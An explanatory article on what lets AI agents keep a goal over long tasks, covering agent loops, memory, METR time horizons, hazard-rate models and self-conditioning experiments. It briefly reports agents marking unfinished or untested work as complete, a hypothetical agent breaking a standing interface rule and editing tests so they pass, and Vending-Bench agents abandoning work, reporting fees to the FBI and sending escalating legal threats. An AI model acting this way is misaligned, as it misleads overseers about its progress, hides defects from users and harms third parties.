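# What Lets an AI System Sustain a Goal Over a Long Task: Memory, Planning, Error Correction and Scaffolding

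## What it means for a system to sustain a goal

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by acting repeatedly, with a language model choosing each action. The model is a trained neural network that, on its own, can only turn input text into output text. Software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, carries out the actions the model chooses, such as running commands, editing files and searching the web, and returns the results. Users now give agents programming work that takes hours or days.

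*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, notes that models able to solve very hard reasoning problems in one pass still forget earlier decisions, report half-finished jobs as done or move away from the original goal once a task runs for hours. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the rest of the system has to preserve the goal. How it does so largely determines which of these failures are likely.

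### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the local machine and the user's request. The model responds with either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as one that prints a file's contents. If the response is a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the request and the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message without a tool request, and control then returns to the user.

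A step is one action plus the result that the model reads back, and a single user request can take hundreds of steps. In Bolin's example, a user asks for a diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The model first requests that the file be printed. When the harness calls the model a second time, the prompt contains everything from the first call, a record of the model's reasoning, its request to print the file, and the file's text. The model can still read the user's request only because the harness has sent it again.

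Codex includes the whole conversation in every request, so OpenAI's servers can answer without a stored copy. If each step adds about k tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), then n steps send a total of k + 2k + … + nk tokens, or roughly kn²/2. With caching, the provider reuses its computation for the unchanged beginning of each prompt, so the model's computing work grows roughly linearly with the number of steps. The cache gives the model no information beyond what the prompt contains.

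Anthropic's interface for its Claude models follows the same pattern. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface is stateless by default, so the developer sends the full conversation with each request, including the model's earlier replies. The developer can even write those replies, and the model has no memory of its own to check them against. A newer option, still in beta, lets the server hold the conversation between requests, though a thread expires five minutes after its last request. The conversation is then stored on Anthropic's machines instead of the developer's, but the model depends on it just as much.

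Some things do outlast a call. *Planarian* (2026), a paper on managing the state of agents, counts files, running processes and the condition of outside network services as an agent's environment state. An edit from Monday is still on disk on Tuesday, but the model learns of it only by reading the file, which rarely records why the agent made the edit or what was to come next. Training also leaves general habits in the model's weights, but nothing about the particular job. A specific goal therefore survives from one step to the next only if the harness, the environment or a person supplies it again. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) similarly argues that in conversation, language models take their objectives from the latest prompt at each turn, which favours whatever is plausible at that moment over earlier commitments.

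The model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, also limits the loop. When a long run fills the window, harnesses commonly use compaction, which replaces older text with a shorter version. The system then keeps its goal only if the shorter version includes it.

### Long tasks, long contexts and lasting memory

Context window size is only one of three properties that writers on the subject often confuse. Chen and colleagues distinguish them by what each describes. A long horizon is a property of the task, which takes many successive decisions or actions to complete. A long context is a property of the model and the servers that run it, which can take in many tokens in a single call. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system, and it exists if information from one step or session remains available at a later one, whether in the context, an outside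 store or the weights.

A long task, a long context and lasting memory can each occur without the other two. An agent that sorts ten thousand emails into folders has a very long task, but it needs neither a long context nor lasting memory, because each step requires only the instructions and the next email, and the inbox shows which emails remain. A model that reads a thousand-page contract in one call and answers one question about it uses a long context, but its task has a single step and it carries nothing over to its next session. As an example of lasting memory alone, Chen and colleagues point to an assistant that stores a user's preferences across short, unrelated exchanges.

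The email case is unusually easy because the inbox doubles as a record of progress. Most long tasks need a record that someone designs. *SKILL.state* (2026) describes an extreme example. At each step, its harness gives the model a fixed specification of the procedure, a structured record of the current state and the latest observation, but none of the model's earlier actions or reasoning. The model proposes a change to the record, ordinary code validates and applies it, and the harness then executes the chosen action. As long as the record stays compact, the prompt can stay short for a procedure of any length. However, any information that doesn't fit in the record is lost by the next step, so its designer has to foresee what later steps will need.

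A test in which a model finds one fact among a million tokens measures how well it retrieves information from its context, but provides little evidence about whether an agent built on that model would still be doing the right job after five hundred steps.

### Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal

AI researchers worked out what it means to hold on to a goal well before language models existed. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, set out the conditions under which an agent can drop its goals. Their central notion is the persistent goal, which an agent keeps until it believes either that it has achieved the goal or that the goal is impossible. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate the formal definition. For an agent x and a condition p, in slightly simplified notation, it runs:

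P-GOAL(x, p) = CHOOSE(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, not p) ∧ BEFORE( BEL(x, p) or BEL(x, never p), not CHOOSE(x, LATER p) )

The first part means that x has chosen a future in which p becomes true. The second means that x believes p is not true yet. The third means that x can give up the choice only after coming to believe that p is true or never will be, so a distraction or a lost note is not a permitted reason.

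Cohen and Levesque's theory describes agents in terms of belief and choice, but a designer can use it without settling whether a machine has a mind. Creel (2005), in a thesis also titled *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, observes that they meant it as a specification for designing artificial agents, not as a logic for agents to reason with. Attributing goals to language models still calls for caution. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) warns that models learn to imitate human behaviour, so text that looks goal-directed is weak evidence of a goal. It looks instead for a corresponding state in the model's internal computations. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) uses a behavioural criterion, under which an agent shows commitment if a measure of its intention stays high from some point on and falls substantially only when the agent believes the goal is accomplished or no longer feasible.

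The behavioural reading is more workable for an agent made of a model and a harness, because the goal may be stored in a text file and not in the network. On this reading, an agent's "belief" that it has finished is whatever record or judgement it acts on when it stops.

Taken literally, Cohen and Levesque's definition would have an agent carry on after its user had cancelled the job. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) describes an agent that meets the definition as fanatically committed. But Cohen and Levesque also allow commitments that depend on other beliefs and goals, and an AI agent's commitment would naturally depend on the belief that the user still wants the work.

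The theory's leniency is more troublesome in practice. The stopping rule lets an agent stop once it believes it has finished, so an agent that is wrong about this can stop without breaking the rule. Munindar Singh also objected that the theory lets a goal persist, and even come true, without the agent doing anything. Creel and colleagues respond by adding the assumption that agents do not put off acting forever.

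### Four requirements and a running example

Applying the definition and its gaps to the agent loop gives four requirements. A representation of the goal must keep reaching the model. The goal must also still govern what the agent does, as Singh's objection shows. The agent must know how much of the work is done, because a false belief about progress would allow it to stop. Finally, it must repair its errors. The older theory also covers this last requirement. Wooldridge and Jennings (1994), in *Cohen and Levesque*, include among the properties of intention that agents track whether their attempts succeed and are inclined to try again when they fail.

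Suppose a team asks an agent to replace an outdated date-handling component in a code library, a package of functions that other people's programs call. The library has sixty files, and the work takes several sessions, each starting with a fresh context. The team also sets a standing rule that the agent must not change the public interface, meaning the function names, inputs and outputs that those programs depend on.

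The persistent goal is to migrate the library without changing its interface, so an agent that finishes the migration but breaks the interface has not achieved it. The rule against changing the interface is not a persistent goal by itself, because a persistent goal must be something the agent believes is not yet true, and the interface is intact from the start. The rule is easier to forget than the migration because nothing in the code is a reminder of it, while every unconverted file shows that the migration is unfinished.

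Representation can fail at the first boundary between sessions. The second session opens with an instruction to continue and a summary that covers the converted files and the new component but leaves out the rule. The agent hasn't decided to abandon the rule, but nothing the model now reads forbids renaming a function. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic's engineers on the underlying difficulty: "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

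*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) tests what happens when an agent loses the record of its commitments. The agent played interactive puzzle games over 200 to 400 actions, with an external store that held its current commitments. On one game, removing the store raised the measure of goal abandonment from 0.00 to 1.00, the worst possible score, while a separate measure of error stayed at zero. The result comes from three runs, only two of which yielded an abandonment score, but it shows that an agent can lose its commitments while another part of its performance looks sound.

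A rule in the context helps sustain a goal only if it also affects which actions the model chooses. In the migration, the rule may still be at the top of the prompt when a test fails two hundred steps later. Adding an input to a public function would make the test pass, and the model does so despite the rule. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) studies how a record affects behaviour. Its agents kept their own written record of a project and had to carry out each permitted step exactly once, refuse blocked or cancelled steps, and distinguish a passing mention of finished work from an order to redo it. Both open agents failed at every project size when the record was in text form. Having the agent reason at each turn fixed the problem only for a frontier agent. According to the same paper, compliance with standing instructions is known to decay as they accumulate,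 which makes it harder to maintain a rule from the first file to the sixtieth. Researchers use the term "goal drift" for an agent's conduct moving away from its goal during a run.

An agent can also misjudge its progress, which is harder to notice. In the third session, the agent finds fifty files that use the new component, concludes that the migration is finished and reports it as done. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of Anthropic's engineering work, reports that the company observed this failure and also saw agents mark features complete without testing them from end to end. Cohen and Levesque's rule permits such an agent to stop, since it believes it has achieved the goal. Preventing the error therefore requires a better record of progress or a check that does not depend on the agent's impression.

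An agent may also stop early because it is running out of context, which looks similar from outside. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks prematurely as it neared its context limit, and that engineers added context resets to the harness in response. The trigger appears to have been the shrinking space rather than a judgement about the work, so this is much closer to dropping a goal for a reason that the definition does not allow. A list of the ten remaining files would help the agent that miscounted, but it might do little for one that was running out of context.

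Finally, errors can outlast the session that produced them. If the agent tries to convert all sixty files at once, it may run out of context halfway and leave code that does not run, with no note of what it was doing. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* also lists this pattern. The next session has to work out which files are half-converted, and it may mistake a broken function for the intended design and change others to match. The changed public function is harder to catch than code that does not run. If the agent has also altered the library's own tests to fit the new version, every test passes and the break appears only in other people's programs. A later session could find it by comparing the interface with the original, but it has no reason to do so if the rule is no longer in its context.

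## How success falls as tasks get longer

Each additional step gives an agent another chance to make an error that isn't corrected, so success should fall as tasks get longer. Researchers have measured how fast it falls, and some have tried to infer from the shape of the decline whether agents recover from their mistakes. This is difficult because in most tests the longer tasks are also harder.

### METR's time horizon

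The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that AI models complete in half of their attempts. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled human two hours.

METR measures human times by paying professionals to attempt the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have about five years of relevant experience but little or no prior knowledge of the project, so their times resemble those of a new hire or a freelancer. For most tasks, METR uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. It runs each agent six times on every task, scores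 the results automatically and reviews suspicious runs for cheating.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In slightly adapted notation, they give METR's original curve as:

ln( P / (1 − P) ) = α − β log₂(t)

Here P is the probability of success on a task that takes a human t minutes. The number α reflects the agent's general ability, and β sets how sharply the odds of success fall with each doubling of task length. At P = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives P = 80%.

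A model's 50% and 80% horizons can differ greatly. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Someone who needs the agent to succeed 80% of the time, rather than 50%, therefore has to limit it to tasks less than a fifth as long.

The time horizon measures how long tasks take humans, not how long an agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go that a person would build up by trial and error. METR also does not count work as a longer task because it contains many independent pieces. It would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same rule, sorting ten thousand emails is a task of a few seconds, because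 misfiling one email does not affect the next. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent needs the record of progress described earlier for this kind of work.

### The newest readings

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, slightly more than tripling each year. Growth has since sped up. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the rate at about tenfold a year after METR enlarged its set of tasks in early 2026.

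METR released its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to The Information's account of the results, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is again about tenfold a year.

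Time horizons this long are hard to measure precisely. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". The longest tasks in that suite, Time Horizon 1.1, take humans about 30 hours. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. If an agent succeeds at nearly every task in a suite, only a few long tasks are left to show where its success rate drops to half.

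METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the wide interval to a shortage of very long tasks and a nearly saturated benchmark, and adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. The November update adds tasks that would take humans far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but these durations are also estimates. The working-week figure is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

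The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but this remains untested.

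The same proportional increase in the horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for AI systems and compared this with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore represents much less progress than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the steady relationship should continue for tasks longer than those in the suite.

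Another dispute is whether these measurements apply to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, Naam's projected horizons are 33 times as long as the one observed inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios depend on how Naam converted a separate index of AI capabilities into projected horizons. Some staff requests may also be impossible for anyone to fulfil.

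The direction of the gap agrees with METR's own findings. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. In the library migration, for instance, a reviewer who knew the team's rule would reject a changed interface that the automatic tests had passed.

### From step accuracy to horizon length

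A simple calculation shows why horizons can grow so quickly. Suppose an agent takes each step correctly with probability p, and the task succeeds only if every step is correct. The chance of completing H steps is then p multiplied by itself H times, or p^H. Setting this equal to the success rate s that the user requires, and taking logarithms of both sides, gives the number of steps the agent can manage:

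H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, an accuracy of 99% per step gives a horizon of 69 steps, and 99.9% gives 693, so an improvement of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times as long. When the accuracy per step, p, is close to 1, the horizon H is approximately 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Two models might therefore score almost equally on a test of single steps even though one can handle far longer tasks.

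The same formula shows that requiring a higher success rate sharply shortens the tasks an agent can handle. An agent with 99.9% accuracy per step can manage 693 steps at a required success rate of 50%, 223 at 80%, and 10 at 99%.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so the chance of a mistake is the same at every step, and that the agent never repairs anything, so a single mistake ruins the task. Neither assumption holds exactly for real agents. Models tend to make somewhat more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, which is called self-conditioning and would shorten the horizon, while repairing mistakes lengthens it. If an agent with 99% accuracy finds and fixes nine out of ten of its errors before they do damage, only one step in a thousand causes lasting harm, and the horizon rises from 69 steps to 693, not counting the steps spent on repairs. For a 200-step migration,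 that raises the chance of success from 13% to 82%.

### Constant and declining hazard

METR's data record human time instead of steps, but the same reasoning applies. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, borrowed the tools of survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next moment given no failure so far. Ord proposed that an agent's hazard rate is roughly constant for each minute that a human would need. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is then:

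P(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord uses this rule to explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model also predicts how the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data, the measured 50% and 80% horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of about 25%, which Ord judged close enough given the noise. Overall, the decay curve fitted METR's results about as well as the logistic curve did, with one fewer parameter.

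Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Human success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would predict about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. This could be because people are better at fixing failed subtasks. It could also be because the results pooled people with different abilities, and the more able would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

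In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard rate change over the course of a task. It adds one parameter, the shape k:

P(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

A shape of 1 gives Ord's constant hazard. Below 1, the hazard declines as the task goes on, and above 1 it rises, as it does for a machine that wears out. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted Hamilton's analysis and gave up the constant rate because the estimated shape was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough evidence, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. The models' estimates clustered around 0.6 and changed little as models improved, while the figure for humans was about 0.37. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout a task, but it did not decline more steeply.

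The shape makes a large difference away from the 50% point. The figures below follow from the Weibull formula for an agent with a two-hour horizon.

| Human time for the task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | k = 0.7 | k = 0.6, typical of agents | k = 0.37, the human value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 85% | 82% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 16% | 20% | 31% |
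| 32 hours | under 0.01% | 0.8% | 3% | 14% |

At the same 50% horizon, a lower shape parameter means more success on very long tasks but less on short ones. The reduction is greatest for horizons that require high reliability. If the 50% horizon is two hours, the 99% horizon is about 1 minute 45 seconds under a constant hazard (a shape of 1), but only about 6 seconds at a shape of 0.6.

The data do not establish that the Weibull curve is the right one, and Ord reports that METR's logistic curve fits slightly better. The choice matters little in the middle of the range. A logistic curve with the slope implied by GPT-5's two readings gives a 24% chance of success on the eight-hour task, close to the Weibull figure for a typical agent. The curves differ more at the extremes. By Ord's account, the 99% horizon is one twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic. Ord leans slightly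 towards the Weibull curve as more plausible before seeing the data, but regards the 99% horizon as deeply uncertain. Much useful work requires that level of reliability, but METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

### Are long tasks longer or just harder?

A declining hazard may mean that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, but it can also arise without any such change, because the tasks in a suite differ in difficulty even when they take humans equally long.

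METR's results for GPT-5 show that those differences are large. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% success rate at that length therefore came mostly from the split between tasks it could do and tasks it could not. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole dataset. When an AI system attempted a task several times, all the attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, that figure would have been only about 60%.

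Suppose a suite has equal numbers of two kinds of task, and the hazard is constant within each kind. On two-hour tasks, the agent succeeds 25% of the time on the hard kind and 75% on the easy kind, so its overall rate is 50%. On eight-hour tasks, which are four times as long, the two rates fall to 0.25⁴, or 0.4%, and 0.75⁴, or 32%. The average is 16%, the same as the Weibull figure for a shape of 0.7. An agent that never repairs an error would therefore appear to have a declining hazard, because nearly all its successes on long tasks come from the easy kind. Ord had already raised this possibility in the 2025 paper. The gap between 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans is therefore weak evidence that humans correct errors better, especially since the human figure also pools different people.

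METR describes the horizon as a measure of a task's difficulty. A task that takes an expert eight hours usually has more steps than one that takes ten minutes, but it may also demand rarer knowledge or a less obvious idea. An agent may fail the longer task because it lost track of what it was doing after several hours' worth of progress, or because it could not do one essential part. Better memory or checking would help far more with the first kind of failure than the second.

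### Human time against agent steps

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, partly separated the effect of task length from that of the kind of work. They built 396 tasks, divided equally among software engineering, web research and document processing. Each field had 33 tasks in each of four ranges of estimated human time, from under 5 minutes to over 2 hours. Ten open-weight models attempted every task three times in each of two harnesses, one of which added a notepad, producing 23,392 completed runs. The figures below come from the harness without the notepad.

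Averaged over all models and fields, the share of runs that fully succeeded fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 60% and then 51% as tasks got longer, and was 52% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues also gave partial credit by dividing each task into three to six weighted subtasks and adding up the weights of those completed. These partial-credit scores differed sharply between fields.

| Field | Under 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
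|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The software score halved, while the document score hardly changed. Khanal and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of actions each kind of task requires. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls from an agent, because the model can read in one call what a person reads line by line. A software task that takes a person as long needs 15 to 25. Under the step formula, an agent with 97% accuracy per step would succeed on 83% of six-step tasks and 54% of twenty-step tasks, even if both took a person the same time. Human time is therefore a poor predictor of an agent's success when the work is mostly reading.

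Khanal and colleagues also argue that success falls faster than it would if errors were independent. Qwen3 30B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, succeeded on 76% of the shortest tasks. If a task of 30 to 120 minutes were like four short ones with independent errors, the model would succeed 33% of the time, but it succeeded only 22% of the time. They attribute the shortfall to persistent errors, since an agent that has formed a wrong idea tends to stick with it.

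The evidence for this is mixed. The same calculation predicts 74% for DeepSeek V3, one of the strongest models in the study, but the model reached 85%. The factor of four is a rough guess. The average success rate also did not fall between the two longest ranges. Each run was limited to a set number of steps and 120,000 input tokens, which may have cut off some long tasks that the agent could have finished.

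Another finding by Khanal and colleagues points to difficulty as a possible cause of failure on long tasks. The share of runs by the model GLM-4.5 Air that ended before it completed a single subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. They read this as a sign that early errors persist. Yet they had ordered the subtasks from simplest to hardest, and an agent that cannot finish the simplest one has done little correct work for an error to undo. The longest tasks may just have been harder to begin. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment in which every step is equally easy and only the number of steps changes.

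## How earlier mistakes lead to later ones

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) held the difficulty of each step nearly constant and varied only the number of steps. They distinguish planning (deciding what steps to take and in what order) from execution (carrying them out). When an agent fails a long task, it is often unclear which one failed. To isolate execution, the researchers designed a task that requires no planning and no knowledge from outside the prompt.

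### The running-sum experiment

The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the user names a word, and the model must look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. If the total is 57 and the next word has the value −64, the correct answer is −7. The model gets its whole plan from the user's words and all the facts it needs from the dictionary, so any mistake is one of execution.

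Sinha and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. Turn accuracy counts an answer as correct if the total changed by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong. Task accuracy is the share of runs in which every total so far has been right.

The researchers tested seven models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families, without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first step. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. By the step formula, a model with a constant 99% accuracy per step would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, even though first-step accuracy left almost no room for improvement.

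The models stayed almost perfectly accurate over many turns when they only had to look up a number or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given each number and had to add it to their own running total, and faster when they also had to look up the number. The models therefore had most trouble keeping a record up to date while doing something else, which an agent on a long task has to do constantly.

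### Editing the model's history

Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on. This could be because the context was getting longer, or because it contained more and more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. Any drop from turn 1 with a fully correct history is due to the length of the context, and any further drop with a history of the same length that contains errors is due to the errors.

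Both causes lowered accuracy. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with a correct history, and it fell further as the share of inserted errors rose. Since turn accuracy disregards a wrong starting total, this further drop means the models had become worse at the update itself, rather than simply carrying the inserted errors into later answers. The step formula leaves out this effect, which is called self-conditioning.

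Three larger models, each with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B), were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they still got worse as the share of errors in it rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because training rewards a model for predicting the likely continuation of a text, and another wrong sum is a likely continuation of a transcript full of wrong sums. The same tendency lets models pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, and larger models are better at that. The experiment did not test this explanation.

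Reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all correct. Their training may have made them aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. The harness also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models reasoned afresh each time. In the reasoning that Sinha and colleagues inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. They may therefore have avoided self-conditioning by ignoring those answers rather than by noticing that they were wrong. Ignoring past answers would offer less protection in work where each step has to build on the agent's earlier output.

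Other remedies were less successful. Prompting the Gemma 3 models to reason step by step, without the special training, did not remove the effect. Sinha and colleagues also told models to recheck their previous total at every turn. This helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing, partly because they made arithmetic errors while rechecking. Taking a majority vote over several answers helped only slightly.

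Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when the harness kept only the most recent turns in the context, and it did better the fewer turns the harness kept. Dropping old turns removes earlier errors and also shortens the context, so this test does not show how much each change contributed. The method works for the running sum because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past. In the library migration, it would discard the team's rule about the public interface along with the mistakes.

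### Many steps in a single reply

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and searched for the longest list they could add up in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not exceed six steps. With written reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These results are from 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several newer models. The gap between six steps and hundreds shows how much a model gains from writing down intermediate results that it can read back.

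A network could in principle learn to add a list of numbers in parallel rather than one by one, so Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel. The pattern was similar, and without written reasoning no model could reliably multiply even two matrices.

The running sum is much simpler than an agent's usual work, so Sinha and colleagues looked for a similar effect in failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that about 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, 33% in WebShop, a simulated shop, and 20% in GAIA, a test for general assistants. These figures are only suggestive. They come from annotations that mention repeated mistakes, and an agent may repeat a mistake simply because it doesn't know a better method.

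### Derailment in Vending-Bench

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) observed what happens after a mistake in a much longer and less controlled task. Their company, Andon Labs, built a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. It finds suppliers, orders goods by email, sets prices and collects the money. It instructs a second agent to do physical work, such as restocking the machine. Each decision is easy, but a run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses around 25 million tokens. The model receives only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, though it can save notes outside the context.

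The results varied widely from run to run, and every model had runs that collapsed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but in its worst run it sold nothing and finished with $476.

Many of the collapses began with the same small error. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived and gave the order to restock the machine. Sometimes the goods arrived later in the day, so the restocking failed. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents invented elaborate false explanations instead.

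In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent concluded that the system had failed and declared the business closed. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, the agent reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. It then refused further prompts to continue, writing "The business is dead". Most of its money was still in the account. Cohen and Levesque's definition permits giving up here, since the agent believed its goal was impossible, but that belief was wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, checked its stock once before a delivery arrived and then accused the supplier of theft. It sent increasingly extreme legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

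A collapse in one run of OpenAI's o3-mini resembles self-conditioning more closely. After a similar confusion about a delivery, the model began describing its tool requests in ordinary sentences instead of issuing them in the required format, and it continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended. Sinha and colleagues saw a similar effect of format in their experiment, where models stopped reasoning step by step if their earlier turns contained only answers. However, Backlund and Petersson did not edit any agent's history, so they could not show that the earlier messages caused the later ones.

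Recovery was rare but possible. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up on its business and spent hundreds of messages on complaints and stories about itself. Eventually it noticed that a delivery email, which was evidence from outside its own account of events, was dated later than its failed attempt to restock. This led it to try again, and it made some sales.

### Why a full context window does not explain the collapses

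Limited context could explain why the models stopped making sales, so Backlund and Petersson compared the average day each model's 30,000-token window filled up with the average day its sales stopped.

| Model | Window full (day) | Sales stop (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
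| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.167, which Backlund and Petersson take as evidence against the idea that growing input alone causes the decline. But the low figure depends on a single model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, and without it the correlation is about 0.81. That model's average and worst results are identical, as they would be if they came from one run. Even a high correlation would not prove that growing input alone causes the decline, because a model that uses fewer tokens per simulated day tends to reach both points later.

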